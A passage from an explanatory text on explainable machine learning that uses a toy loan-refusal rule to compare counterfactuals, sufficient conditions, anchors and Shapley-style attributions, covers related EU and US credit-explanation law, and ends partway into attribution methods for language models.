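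An operator with a small credit model could reasonably ask for this kind of proof, for instance that a higher income never lowers anyone's score. The competition includes similar checks on other networks. A language model with eight billion parameters is nearly 60 times as large as the biggest network on the list and over 100,000 times as large as its vision transformers. A safety limit for text would also be hard to express as a range of numbers.

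## What would have changed the decision, and what was enough for it

An applicant refused a loan wants to know what would have got her the money, and may have no use for a model of the lender, however simple. A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have received a different decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations give such explanations for all automated decisions, favourable or not. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells her that £45,000 would have been enough. She can use this to understand the refusal, contest it if the lender has her income wrong, or work towards a better result next time.

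### Searching for the nearest change

Many changes would win the loan, including a tenfold rise in income, so the analyst looks for a small one. Wachter and colleagues search for the changed input *x′* that solves

min<sub>*x′*</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ · (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)<sup>2</sup> + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *x* is the applicant's real data, *f*(*x′*) is the model's output for the changed data, and *y′* is the output she wants. The squared term penalizes missing that output, and *d* measures how far the changed data are from her own. The analyst starts from a random *x′*, adjusts it to minimize the total, then raises λ, which multiplies the squared term, and repeats until the output is close enough to the target. The software used to train a model can also run this search, adjusting the data while keeping the model's weights fixed.

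The search can get stuck at a change that is only the best among similar changes, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result. For the loan applicant with three noes, starting from her own data would fail, because her gradients are zero in both smooth versions of the lender's rule and the search would have no direction to move in. The person who receives the explanation doesn't need access to the model, but the software Wachter and colleagues used to find it needs gradients, which the lender has and an outsider usually does not.

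The choice of distance largely determines which change counts as nearest. Wachter and colleagues suggest

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x<sub>k</sub>* − *x′<sub>k</sub>*| / MAD<sub>*k*</sub>

where MAD<sub>*k*</sub>, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between a person's value for input *k* and the median value. If it is €10,000 for income and four years for the credit record, then earning €15,000 more costs 1.5 and a record two years longer costs 0.5. An input that varies a lot between people is cheap to change. The formula breaks down for a yes/no input on which most people give the same answer, because the typical gap is then zero, and the analyst has to set a cost by hand.

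Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones keeps the explanation short. Suppose an applicant needs two more points, and each step on either of two inputs adds one. With squared differences, two steps on one input total 4 and one step on each totals 2, so the search spreads the change over both. With absolute differences, both options total 2, and if one input adds slightly more per step, changing it alone gives the smallest total.

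Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for changes to these inputs that would have given each of five students an average prediction. With unweighted squared differences, the search mostly changed the earlier grades, because their small range meant that changing them added little to the distance. It produced grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 4. With weighted absolute differences, it changed the exam score instead.

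The search also proposed values such as 0.3 for race, which the data record only as 0 or 1. The researchers therefore ran the search once with race fixed at each value and kept the result nearer to the student's actual data. For both Black students, that result raised the exam score and changed race to white. No student could act on such advice, but an operator could learn from it that the network uses race. The results for the three white students left race unchanged, so an operator who saw only those would have had no hint of this.

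### Changes a person can make

Wachter and colleagues also explained a model of diabetes risk whose inputs include age and number of pregnancies. They kept every input within the range of the training data, which rules out impossible values but still allows impossible changes, such as lowering a patient's age from 50 to 30. An analyst can prevent such changes by holding these inputs fixed or letting them move in only one direction.

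When some inputs are held fixed, there may be no counterfactual. If the loan applicant cannot raise her income, no change to her record or home will get her the loan. She would probably rather hear this than get a suggestion she cannot follow.

The search also treats the inputs as independent, so it may raise someone's income without changing her job or working hours. Wachter and colleagues defend this partly on the grounds that people can use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data, and such mistakes are usually independent. The assumption works less well for advice about what to change in one's life, because a new job might raise an applicant's income but shorten her time with her current employer, and a lender may count both.

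### What was enough for the decision

A sufficient condition is a set of input values that fixes the decision whatever the other inputs are. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that rejects a paper because it has more than 10 pages and a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of its content. An applicant's complete file is always a sufficient condition for the decision about her, but it is uninformative, and she learns more from a condition that contains fewer values.

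With many inputs, even the shortest condition that carries a full guarantee may be too long to read. In 2018 the creators of LIME introduced anchors, which relax the guarantee. An anchor is a condition that the applicant's data meet, and two numbers describe it:

- precision: of the cases that meet the condition, the share that get the same decision as hers;
- coverage: of all cases, the share that meet the condition.

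The analyst chooses a minimum precision, say 95%, and looks for the anchor with the greatest coverage that reaches it. The software starts with an empty condition and adds one input value at a time. It estimates the precision of the promising candidates by submitting random cases that meet them. For the loan applicant with three noes, the exact figures are:

| Condition | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
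| none | 5/8 | 1 |
| short record | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| no home | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| low income | 1 | 1/2 |
| short record and no home | 1 | 1/4 |

Low income is the best anchor at a 95% minimum. Both it and the last condition are fully sufficient.

An operator can test a proposed anchor with few cases. If the lender refuses all of 59 random cases that meet the condition, the operator can be 95% confident that the anchor's precision is at least 95%, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05. The test needs 59 cases whether there are three inputs or 300, but an operator who tries many conditions and reports the best one needs more. Even with a precision of 95%, something else in the applicant's file may have mattered.

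Like Shapley values, precision depends on how the analyst draws the random cases. If everyone with a long record owned a home and nobody else did, "no home" would have a precision of 100% among real applicants. It would stay at 75% if the analyst drew each feature independently.

### Three true answers about one refusal

The refused applicant now has three kinds of explanation, all of them correct:

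| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What are the smallest changes that would have won approval? | a high income and a long record, or a high income and a home |
| What was enough for the refusal? | low income, or the lack of both a record and a home |
| How much does replacing each answer at random add, on average, to the chance of a different decision? | income 5/24, record 2/24, home 2/24 |

The sufficient conditions determine the smallest changes that would reverse the refusal. The lender refuses the applicant as long as either condition holds, so a successful change has to remove both. Raising her income removes one, and gaining a record or a home removes the other.

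The smallest changes that would have won approval are the right basis for advising the applicant. An operator who read only the influence scores might advise her to raise her income, which has the highest score, and the lender would refuse her again. A clerk who suspects typing errors in the file learns more from the sufficient conditions. If the income entry is correct, the refusal stands whatever mistakes the other two entries contain, and the clerk can stop checking. The list of smallest changes cannot establish this by itself, because a larger change might have won approval without a higher income.

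### Too many answers, and answers that expire

These lists are short because the lender asks only three questions. Suppose another lender asks 20 yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least ten yeses. An applicant with 20 noes could get the loan by changing any ten answers, which she can do in 184,756 ways. Any eleven of her noes were enough for the refusal, which makes 167,960 sufficient conditions, all the same length. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024), a mathematical study of such conditions, notes that their number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

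Someone has to choose which counterfactuals to report. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several and considering what those people can change. A lender that relies on a forbidden factor could leave out every counterfactual that involves it, and the ones it reported would still be true.

Advice also goes out of date. Wachter and colleagues offer guidance only about the current model, and an applicant may need years to follow it. Suppose the refused applicant follows the explanation by raising her income and buying a home, but the lender has since stopped considering home ownership and now requires a long record. It refuses her again. The explanation still describes the old decision correctly, and she could still use it to contest that decision, but she can rely on it as advice only if the lender will honour it after updating the model.

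### How hard the shortest answer is to find

Barceló and colleagues measured how hard it is to compute explanations for models with yes/no inputs. They assumed full access to the model, so these difficulties affect its owner too:

| Task | Tree | Points score | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the decision | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Check that a condition is sufficient | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
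| Find the shortest sufficient condition | NP-complete | fast | Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete |

Nobody knows a method that solves an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup>-complete problem would probably still be hard even for a computer that could solve NP-complete problems instantly.

For a points score, sorting the inputs by value is enough to find both the smallest change that would reverse a decision and the shortest condition sufficient for it. One version of the loan rule gives two points for a high income and one each for a long record and a home, and approves at three. The refused applicant has no points. The analyst finds the smallest change by adding the most valuable missing points first, and income plus either of the others brings her to three. The analyst finds the shortest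 sufficient condition by fixing the most valuable answer first. With her low income fixed, she could get at most two points, so low income alone is enough for refusal.

Trees are harder because a sufficient condition for refusal has to contradict every path that leads to approval. Suppose a tree tests income, then the record, then the home. One path to approval requires a high income and a long record, and the other requires a high income, a short record and a home. Low income contradicts both. With hundreds of such paths, finding the fewest answers that contradict all of them can take impractically long. Finding the smallest change that would lead to approval is easier, because the analyst can take the paths one at a time and count how many of the applicant's answers would have to change for each. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) finds that even a near-shortest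 sufficient condition is hard to guarantee.

An operator can always read *some* sufficient condition off a tree by following the applicant's path. If the tree tested first for a home and then for a record, her path would end in a refusal after she failed both tests. The operator would report that she had neither a home nor a record, and might not notice that her low income alone was enough to refuse her.

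Even checking a proposed condition on a neural network is hard, because the analyst must rule out exceptions among all combinations of the remaining inputs. But these results describe the worst cases. Verification tools that prove limits on a network's output can often check a condition on a small network.

Analysts can make the task easier by accepting a condition from which nothing more can be dropped, even if a shorter one exists. They start with the applicant's whole file and remove one value at a time, putting it back if the decision is no longer certain without it. The result depends on the order. Removing income first leads to "short record and no home", while removing the record first leads to "low income". This is fast for decision trees and points scores because each step needs only one easy check.

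This shortcut is not reliable for anchors, because adding a value can lower precision. For example, the lender refuses 5/8 of all applicants but only half of homeowners. If it refuses a low-income homeowner with a short record, adding "owns a home" to an empty condition lowers precision from 5/8 to 1/2. Adding "low income" then raises it to 1. An analyst who stopped when precision fell would miss the explanation.

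*Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) shows that the difficulty partly disappears for global explanations, which cover all decisions at once. The average certainty over all cases never falls as more inputs become known, and the paper uses this to compute global explanations efficiently and with guarantees. In the loan example, knowing only income makes the decision 81% certain on average, knowing income and the record raises this to 87.5%, and complete certainty requires all three inputs. A global condition without exceptions must include every input that ever matters, which in practice is often nearly all of them. An operator with one contested refusal needs the local explanation, which remains hard to compute.

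Engineers can also build the explanation into the model. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proposes networks that output a short sufficient condition themselves. An operator then doesn't have to search for the condition, but proving that it is sufficient is still hard.

### What the law accepts as an explanation

The customer in the Austrian dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract actually had a good credit score, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so telling her that her credit was insufficient explained very little. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score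 workings, top EU court says* (2025), from the news service MLex, reports that the company has to describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their data it used. If the company considers part of this a trade secret, it must disclose that part to a court or supervisory authority, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

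The judgment does not require companies to reveal the whole algorithm. It suggests that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, calls this a good method and cites Wachter and colleagues.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a decision based on most kinds of stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring, significantly affects someone, unless other EU law already grants such a right. In June 2026 the EU postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) by Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation.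 The proposal behind this change postponed Chapter III of the Act, according to the law firm Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on Chapter III's definition of "high-risk", so people may find it hard to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

In the United States, a lender who refuses credit must give the applicant specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to be factors that the lender actually scored, and states that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

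One method the commentary accepts is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants. For a points score, this calculation is the same as a Shapley value with independent draws. In the points version of the loan rule, the averages are 1 for income and 0.5 each for the record and the home, so the refused applicant is furthest below average on income. A notice that listed income, credit record and home ownership would probably comply, but like the influence scores, it would not tell her which changes to combine. The commentary comes closer to requiring a sufficient condition when a lender automatically refuses everyone with, for example, a bankruptcy, because the lender must then disclose that factor.

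The CFPB circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender cannot avoid this duty by using a model it does not understand. It added that explanations fitted after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with dozens of other documents, in a notice that also announced reduced enforcement, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The circular was only guidance, so the statute and regulation still require specific reasons. The agency amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but the main changes listed in the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes, not the reasons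 for refusals.

From 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*. A customer who finds a mistake will want to know whether it caused the denial, and the bank can find out by running the corrected application through the same version of the model.

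## How much an explanation tells about the model

A bank can settle one question about one customer by rerunning a corrected application. People usually expect more from an explanation. An applicant who hears that her income was too low will guess how the lender treats other incomes, and an operator may use the same explanation to predict the next decision. An explanation can support these guesses about unseen cases only if it rules out some models that the decision alone does not.

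### Counting the rules that an explanation excludes

In the loan example, 128 of the 256 possible rules refuse the applicant with three noes. The explanations of her refusal reduce that number by very different amounts:

| What the operator learns about the refusal | Rules left |
|---|---|
| nothing further | 128 |
| a high income and a long record would have won approval | 64 |
| income had the highest Shapley value | 28 |
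| low income was enough for the refusal | 16 |
| a high income and a long record would have won approval, and no smaller change would | 8 |
| the Shapley values were 5/24, 2/24 and 2/24 | 1 |

A counterfactual without a guarantee reveals one more decision, which halves the number of possible rules. If the counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest, the operator also learns that the lender refuses all three applicants who differ from her in one answer. The operator then knows five of the eight decisions, and 2<sup>3</sup> = 8 possible rules remain. The explanation "Low income was enough" fixes the four decisions about people with low incomes and leaves the other four open.

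The three Shapley values are enough to identify the rule. If the operator already knows about the three refusals one change away, 16 rules remain. Income's score ranges from −1/24 to 5/24 across these rules, and only the real rule gives 5/24. Checking all 128 rules shows that the three scores identify the real one even without those extra refusals. The ranking alone would narrow the possibilities much less, since income comes first under 28 of the 128 rules.

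All this works because only 256 rules are possible. With 30 yes/no inputs, there are 1.07 billion combinations of answers, and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual that changes two answers would reveal the decisions for 32 of them: the applicant's own, the 30 that differ from it by one answer, and the counterfactual. Thirty Shapley values of four digits each can form at most 10<sup>120</sup> different reports, but there are about 10<sup>323,000,000</sup> possible rules. A typical report must therefore fit an enormous number of rules, so an operator needs to know something else about the model to conclude anything about other applicants.

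### When a report is informative

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended this kind of reasoning to models with numerical inputs, such as income in euros. They start with the set *F* of models that the recipient considers possible, for instance all decision trees. The decision narrows *F* to *F*<sub>predict</sub>, the models that give this applicant the same output. The explanation narrows it further to *F*<sub>explain</sub>, the models that would also have produced the same explanation. In the loan example, *F* has 256 members, *F*<sub>predict</sub> has 128, and *F*<sub>explain</sub> has 64 after the counterfactual without a guarantee.

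Günther and colleagues compare what the models in the two sets can do, because counting models does not work when the sets are infinite. They imagine a random sample of other applicants. An explanation is informative if, with positive probability, some model in *F*<sub>predict</sub> can produce a pattern of outputs on the sample that no model in *F*<sub>explain</sub> can. It is uninformative if, on practically any finite sample, the models in *F*<sub>explain</sub> can still produce every pattern that the models in *F*<sub>predict</sub> can.

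An explanation can exclude some models and still fail this test. A decision tree's gradient is zero except at its thresholds, so a gradient of zero excludes only trees that have a threshold at exactly the applicant's income. But moving such a threshold by a fraction of a cent produces a tree that is consistent with the explanation and treats everyone else in the sample as before, so the recipient has learned nothing about them. An explanation can also be perfectly faithful, meaning that it matches what the model did, without being informative, as when it merely repeats the decision.

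The main theorems depend on what the recipient knows about the model:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function, even one with a limited slope | a smooth function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
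| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | a tree of any depth |
| Counterfactual, not guaranteed nearest | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth, or a function with a limited slope if the report includes the counterfactual's score |
| Guaranteed nearest counterfactual | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

The gradient, or slope, of a model's score at one applicant does not rule out any pattern of scores for a finite group of other applicants. Suppose an applicant earns €30,000, and the lender reports that her score rises by 0.01 for each extra €1,000. Take any second smooth model that gives her the same score, and any finite group of other applicants. Suppose the closest of them earns €29,950. A third model can match the lender's within €10 of her income and the second model everywhere more than €20 away, with a smooth join in between. This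 third model has the reported slope at €30,000 but gives everyone in the group the same scores as the second model.

A limit on how quickly the model's slope can change prevents this, because the reported slope then has to stay roughly the same for some distance around the applicant. Limiting only how steep the model can be is not enough, since the patch can still be arbitrarily small.

Although SHAP averages over the whole population, an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's overall average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with hers. If incomes and credit records are precise enough, nobody else in a random sample will have exactly her income or length of record. A deep tree can then treat all of them differently without changing her scores. In the loan example, by contrast, six of the other seven combinations share at least one answer with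 hers, which is why her scores tell us so much about the model. The negative result holds even for models that add up a separate contribution from each input, provided the contributions can be arbitrarily complicated. Such models are usually considered the ideal case for SHAP.

A perfect anchor and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual are informative about the model because each establishes its decision for a whole region of cases. An anchor with 99% precision is not, because the exceptions could be anywhere in the region, including where the next applicant falls. Günther and colleagues add that practical counterfactual software searches for a close change without guaranteeing that it is the nearest, so operators normally get uninformative explanations.

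### Adding what the report leaves out

A supplier can make a report informative by including a fact about the model. Suppose a counterfactual applicant scores 0.2 above the cut-off, and the lender can guarantee that €1,000 of income never changes a score by more than 0.01. Then anyone whose income is within €20,000 of the counterfactual applicant's, and who matches it in every other way, would also get the loan. Without the guarantee, the counterfactual shows only that an applicant with those exact values would have got the loan. A guarantee that covers only inputs close to the real applicant's can also be enough. For example, the lender could show that the gradient of her score stays about the same within €2,000 of her income, even if it varies a lot elsewhere.

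The theorem counts an explanation as informative even if it rules out too little for an operator to notice. For example, a decision tree that asks at most ten questions has up to 1,024 endpoints. One of them has to give the applicant her score, so before any explanation the tree could give 1,023 other people any scores. A counterfactual fixes the score at one more endpoint, which leaves 1,022.

Real credit models can be far more complicated than that. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes one that combines five models. One of the five adds up the outputs of 500 trees, each up to eight questions deep. Written as a single tree, that model could be 4,000 questions deep. Its depth is limited, as the theorem requires, but the limit is too high to be useful. Günther and colleagues accept that an explanation must be informative to be useful, but that being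 informative is not enough. They leave the question of *how much* information an explanation carries to future research.

Collecting more explanations does not remove the difficulty. The negative results for gradients, SHAP and counterfactuals without a guarantee also hold for any finite number of explanations, as does the result for imperfect anchors if the anchors do not overlap. A sufficiently flexible model can be made to fit each explanation by changing only a tiny part of it, even when there are a thousand explanations.

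This standard is very strict because it excludes a model only when the explanations contradict it with certainty. If a thousand reports about randomly chosen applicants all put income first, a sensible operator would expect income to come first in most future reports. That expectation can still be reasonable, but the theorem shows that it relies on statistics or on a belief that the lender's model is fairly simple, and the reports do not prove either. Günther and colleagues suggest extending their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability.

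### Answering one question

An operator might not care how many models a report excludes if they could use it to answer one question reliably, such as whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) analysed influence scores as tests in which the user looks at the scores and answers such a question yes or no. Two rates describe how good the test is: how often it is right when the true answer is yes, and how often it is right when the true answer is no. For any guess that ignores the model, these rates add up to 100%. For example, tossing a coin gives 50% and 50%, and always answering "yes" gives 100% and 0%.

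Bilodeau and colleagues proved that tests based on SHAP or integrated gradients can fail to do better than random guessing. The theorem covers every method that is complete, meaning that its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, a condition that includes Shapley's additivity. It requires only a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily qualify.

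Two models can give an input the same SHAP value even though they respond to it in opposite ways. Suppose income is the only input to two credit models, incomes are spread evenly between zero and €100,000, and the applicant earns €50,000. Under model A, her credit score is her income divided by €100,000. Under model B, it is 1 minus that fraction. Both models give her 0.5, which is also the population average, so SHAP gives her income a value of 0 in both cases. A higher income would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, so any conclusion the operator draws from the 0 about the effect of a higher income will be wrong for one of the models.

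Integrated gradients has the same weakness. When a model has only one input, such as income, the method's score for that input is the output for the applicant minus the output for the baseline. The output may peak somewhere between the baseline income and the applicant's income, and be falling by the time it reaches hers. If it is still above the baseline output there, the method gives income a positive score, although earning a little more would lower her output.

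Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, traced the problem to the axioms. They showed that if a method is complete and always gives unused inputs a score of zero, then when a model depends on only one input, that input must get the whole difference from the baseline. They concluded that these axioms are too restrictive and kept only linearity. Their method starts with chosen scores for very simple models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, and builds the scores for complicated models from those.

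With one natural choice for the boxes, an input's score is the average output when that input keeps the applicant's value and all the others vary. The refused loan applicant would get 0 for income and 1/4 each for her record and her lack of a home. These scores are easy to understand because they are the approval rates among people who share each answer with her. But the method would give the €50,000 income a score of 0.5 under both model A and model B, so dropping completeness is not enough to show the applicant whether to look for a better-paid job.

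The theorems concern the worst models in a class, and ordinary trained models might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks. Conclusions drawn from SHAP and integrated gradients were often about as accurate as random guessing. On some of the tabular data, simpler methods did better. These experiments are more worrying for an operator than the theorems, because nobody had designed the networks to defeat the methods.

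Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first deciding on the question, then testing it directly by evaluating the model repeatedly on suitable cases. For models A and B, a single query about an income of €51,000 is enough to answer the question.

Direct queries need access to the model and an operator who knows what to ask. An influence report can help the operator choose the question. The blog post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* uses the term "explainability perfectionism" for rejecting every method whose target isn't perfectly defined, and treats most such criticism as guidance for future research. Günther and colleagues also consider uninformative explanations useful for exploring data or debugging code, where a wrong lead does little harm. A wrong lead matters more when an operator is about to refuse a loan, but the operator can still use a report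 this way and check the lead before acting on it.

Influence scores can also give a sound answer to a carefully chosen question. Analysts often average the sizes of an input's SHAP values over many cases and drop the input if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this practice is unsafe. It constructs a model that depends on an input whose SHAP value is 0 for every case that really occurs. This can happen because SHAP also runs the model on unrealistic cases, which can cancel out the input's effect.

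Their remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before calculating the SHAP values, so that incomes, records and homes appear in all sorts of combinations. If an input's average is still small, it can be dropped with little effect on the model's predictions. They proved this for exact SHAP values and for KernelSHAP, the usual approximation. A bank could use the method to check that a model hardly uses a customer's nationality. The guarantee concerns an average, though, so nationality could still matter in a few unusual cases, and a customer who suspects that hers is one of them needs a direct test.

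### When methods disagree

Many analysts run several methods on the same decision and hope for the same answer. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US companies, and 21 of them had often seen methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. Nearly all accepted that the numbers would differ, because the methods use different scales, but most expected the top inputs, their order and their signs to match.

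Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement. The median correlation between the rankings was below 0.5, according to the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would trust. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

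Different methods can still explain the same model differently. Pratama and Tseng trained their credit model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and explained its outputs with SHAP and LIME. The two methods had eight of their top ten inputs in common, but they put only about 71% of pairs of inputs in the same order. Random rankings would agree on 50%, and with so few inputs the difference between 71% and 50% could be due to chance.

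Pratama and Tseng also cite the score for income as a sign of instability, because it was positive for about half the applicants and negative for the other half. That evidence is weaker, because a low income should raise the estimated risk and a high one should lower it, so even a perfect explanation would produce both signs.

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. For the refused loan applicant, a surrogate fitted only to the nearest cases assigns 0 to every input, while the Shapley values are not all 0, and both results are correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore recommends checking first that the methods explain the same output and use the same inputs, baseline and replacement cases. A method is unstable if its rankings change between repeated runs with identical settings, but SHAP and integrated gradients may differ only because they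 are measuring different things.

*GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between scores of the same type to two choices: how to replace missing inputs and how to divide the inputs' joint effects. It looks for groups of cases in which these choices do not matter. Low-income loan applicants are one such group. If the analyst explains them separately and draws all replacement answers from other low-income applicants, every method gives the record and the home a score of 0, because the lender refuses everyone in the group. An operator learns more from this result than from a compromise between two conflicting rankings for the whole population.

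Closely related inputs can swap places in an explanation's ranking when the lender retrains its model. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can always match the current model, stay the same across equally good models and put every pair of inputs in order. In its simulations, two correlated inputs with equal effects swapped places about half the time. If a report ranks income just above savings, and the two usually rise and fall together, the operator would do better to treat them as tied.

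Models that make identical predictions can have very different explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between such models across 24 datasets. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two models' SHAP feature rankings was below 0.5. Most of the disagreement was between different types of model, such as a linear model and a set of trees. In one example, two models rated a defendant as high-risk, but the main factor was prior convictions for one and age for the other.

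Networks of the same type can also produce different explanations. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, retrained them with different random seeds and found an average correlation of only 0.52 between their attribution maps, which mark the most influential parts of the recording. A company's choice between equally accurate models therefore also affects the explanations it gives its customers.

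Agreement between explanations does not prove that they are accurate either. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared explanations of 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality, and LIME gave the same top input for all of them in every test case. The paper takes this to mean that the models reflect what matters in the data. But SHAP gave different top inputs in 10–12% of comparisons, so LIME may have been too coarse to detect the differences.

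The fit of LIME's linear model, the usual measure of LIME's quality, may not reveal a problem. Patel found that changing how the data recorded one input moved LIME's scores but left the fit almost unchanged. If two methods disagree about something that matters, such as whether a bankruptcy contributed to a refusal, the most reliable way to resolve it is to ignore both rankings and test the model directly. The operator can remove the bankruptcy from the application and run the model again.

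### Depending on the supplier

Whoever supplies an explanation can make it misleading, and the recipient may be unable to tell. A bank that buys its credit model from a vendor often buys the explanations from the same vendor, which has an interest in making the model look good.

Honest suppliers can also mislead people. Pratama and Tseng passed the four most influential inputs for each application to a small language model, which wrote a short rationale. In one case they checked, the rationale listed three factors as raising the applicant's risk although, according to their scores, they had lowered it. The prompt limited what the language model could mention, but nothing checked what it wrote. Pratama and Tseng conclude that somebody has to check the text against the scores. A bank that received only the text could not do this. Correct text would not solve everything, because Günther and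 colleagues' negative results apply even to exact explanations from an honest supplier.

Günther and colleagues cite earlier research showing that explanations are hard to audit after the fact, and the anchor test illustrates one reason. If the vendor explains a refusal with a condition that supposedly leads to refusal 95% of the time, the operator can check this with 59 random cases that meet the condition. An operator who is allowed to query the model can submit 59 invented applications, but otherwise has to wait for real ones. If only one applicant in a thousand meets the condition, finding 59 of them takes about 59,000 decisions, and the vendor may have updated the model by then.

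A bank should therefore negotiate for the right to submit test cases to the exact version of the model that makes its decisions, and for old versions to stay available while customers can still contest the decisions they made. To repeat the calculation behind the explanations, it also needs to know the method, baseline and settings used. If the vendor claims that the model is simple or that its scores change slowly, the bank can ask for a proof or an independent test, since the value of the explanations may depend on that claim. A vendor can provide all of this without publishing its formula. If it refuses, its explanations are no better supported than its other statements about its own product, and a bank employee who has to justify a rejection to a customer should not rely on them alone.

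## Finding what influenced a language model or agent

An operator can test whether a bankruptcy caused a refusal by clearing that field in the application and running the model again. When a language model reads the applicant's letter, there is no such field to clear. The operator could remove a word, a sentence, the whole letter or one of the lender's instructions to the model, and the result may depend on which they remove.

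Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the sentence about Charlie is deleted, "he" refers to John instead. An analyst can replace the sentence with a placeholder, but this creates an unrealistic input, as SHAP's independent draws can.

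Sentences also interact. Suppose a language model applies the lender's rule to a letter that has one sentence each about a high income, a long credit record and a home, and treats anything the letter omits as a "no". The model approves the loan. Deleting either the sentence about the record or the one about the home doesn't change the decision, because the other is enough alongside the high income. An operator who deletes one sentence at a time would therefore conclude that only income mattered.

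### How many runs a comparison takes

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to an approval in one run and a refusal in the next. Even with this randomness switched off, a model on a provider's servers can give different answers to the same prompt. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) attributes this to rounding errors that depend on how many requests the provider processes together.

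An operator therefore has to compare how often each version of a prompt leads to a refusal. If the true rates are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> and the operator runs each version *n* times, the standard error of the measured difference is

√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)/*n* + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)/*n*)

With 100 runs per version and both rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is √0.005, or about 7 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points, so an apparent fall from 55% to 45% could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes 0.5 × (1.96/0.05)<sup>2</sup>, or about 770 runs per version. Rates near 0% or 100% vary less, so if both rates are near 5%, about 150 runs per version are enough for the same margin.

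Testing each sentence of a 98-sentence document this way takes 99 versions, including the original, and about 76,000 runs. Even if none of the sentences mattered, about five would appear to, because each comparison has a 5% chance of a false alarm.

An analyst who can see the probabilities the model assigns to each token can avoid most of this work, because one pass through the model gives the exact probability of the original answer under an edited prompt. But that probability applies only to the original wording. If an edit leads the model to refuse the same loan in different words, the probability falls even though the decision has not changed.

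### Tracing an answer to its sources

ContextCite uses these probabilities to find out which parts of the supplied material led to an answer, or to one statement in it. In one example, a model had answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues explained the answer as follows:

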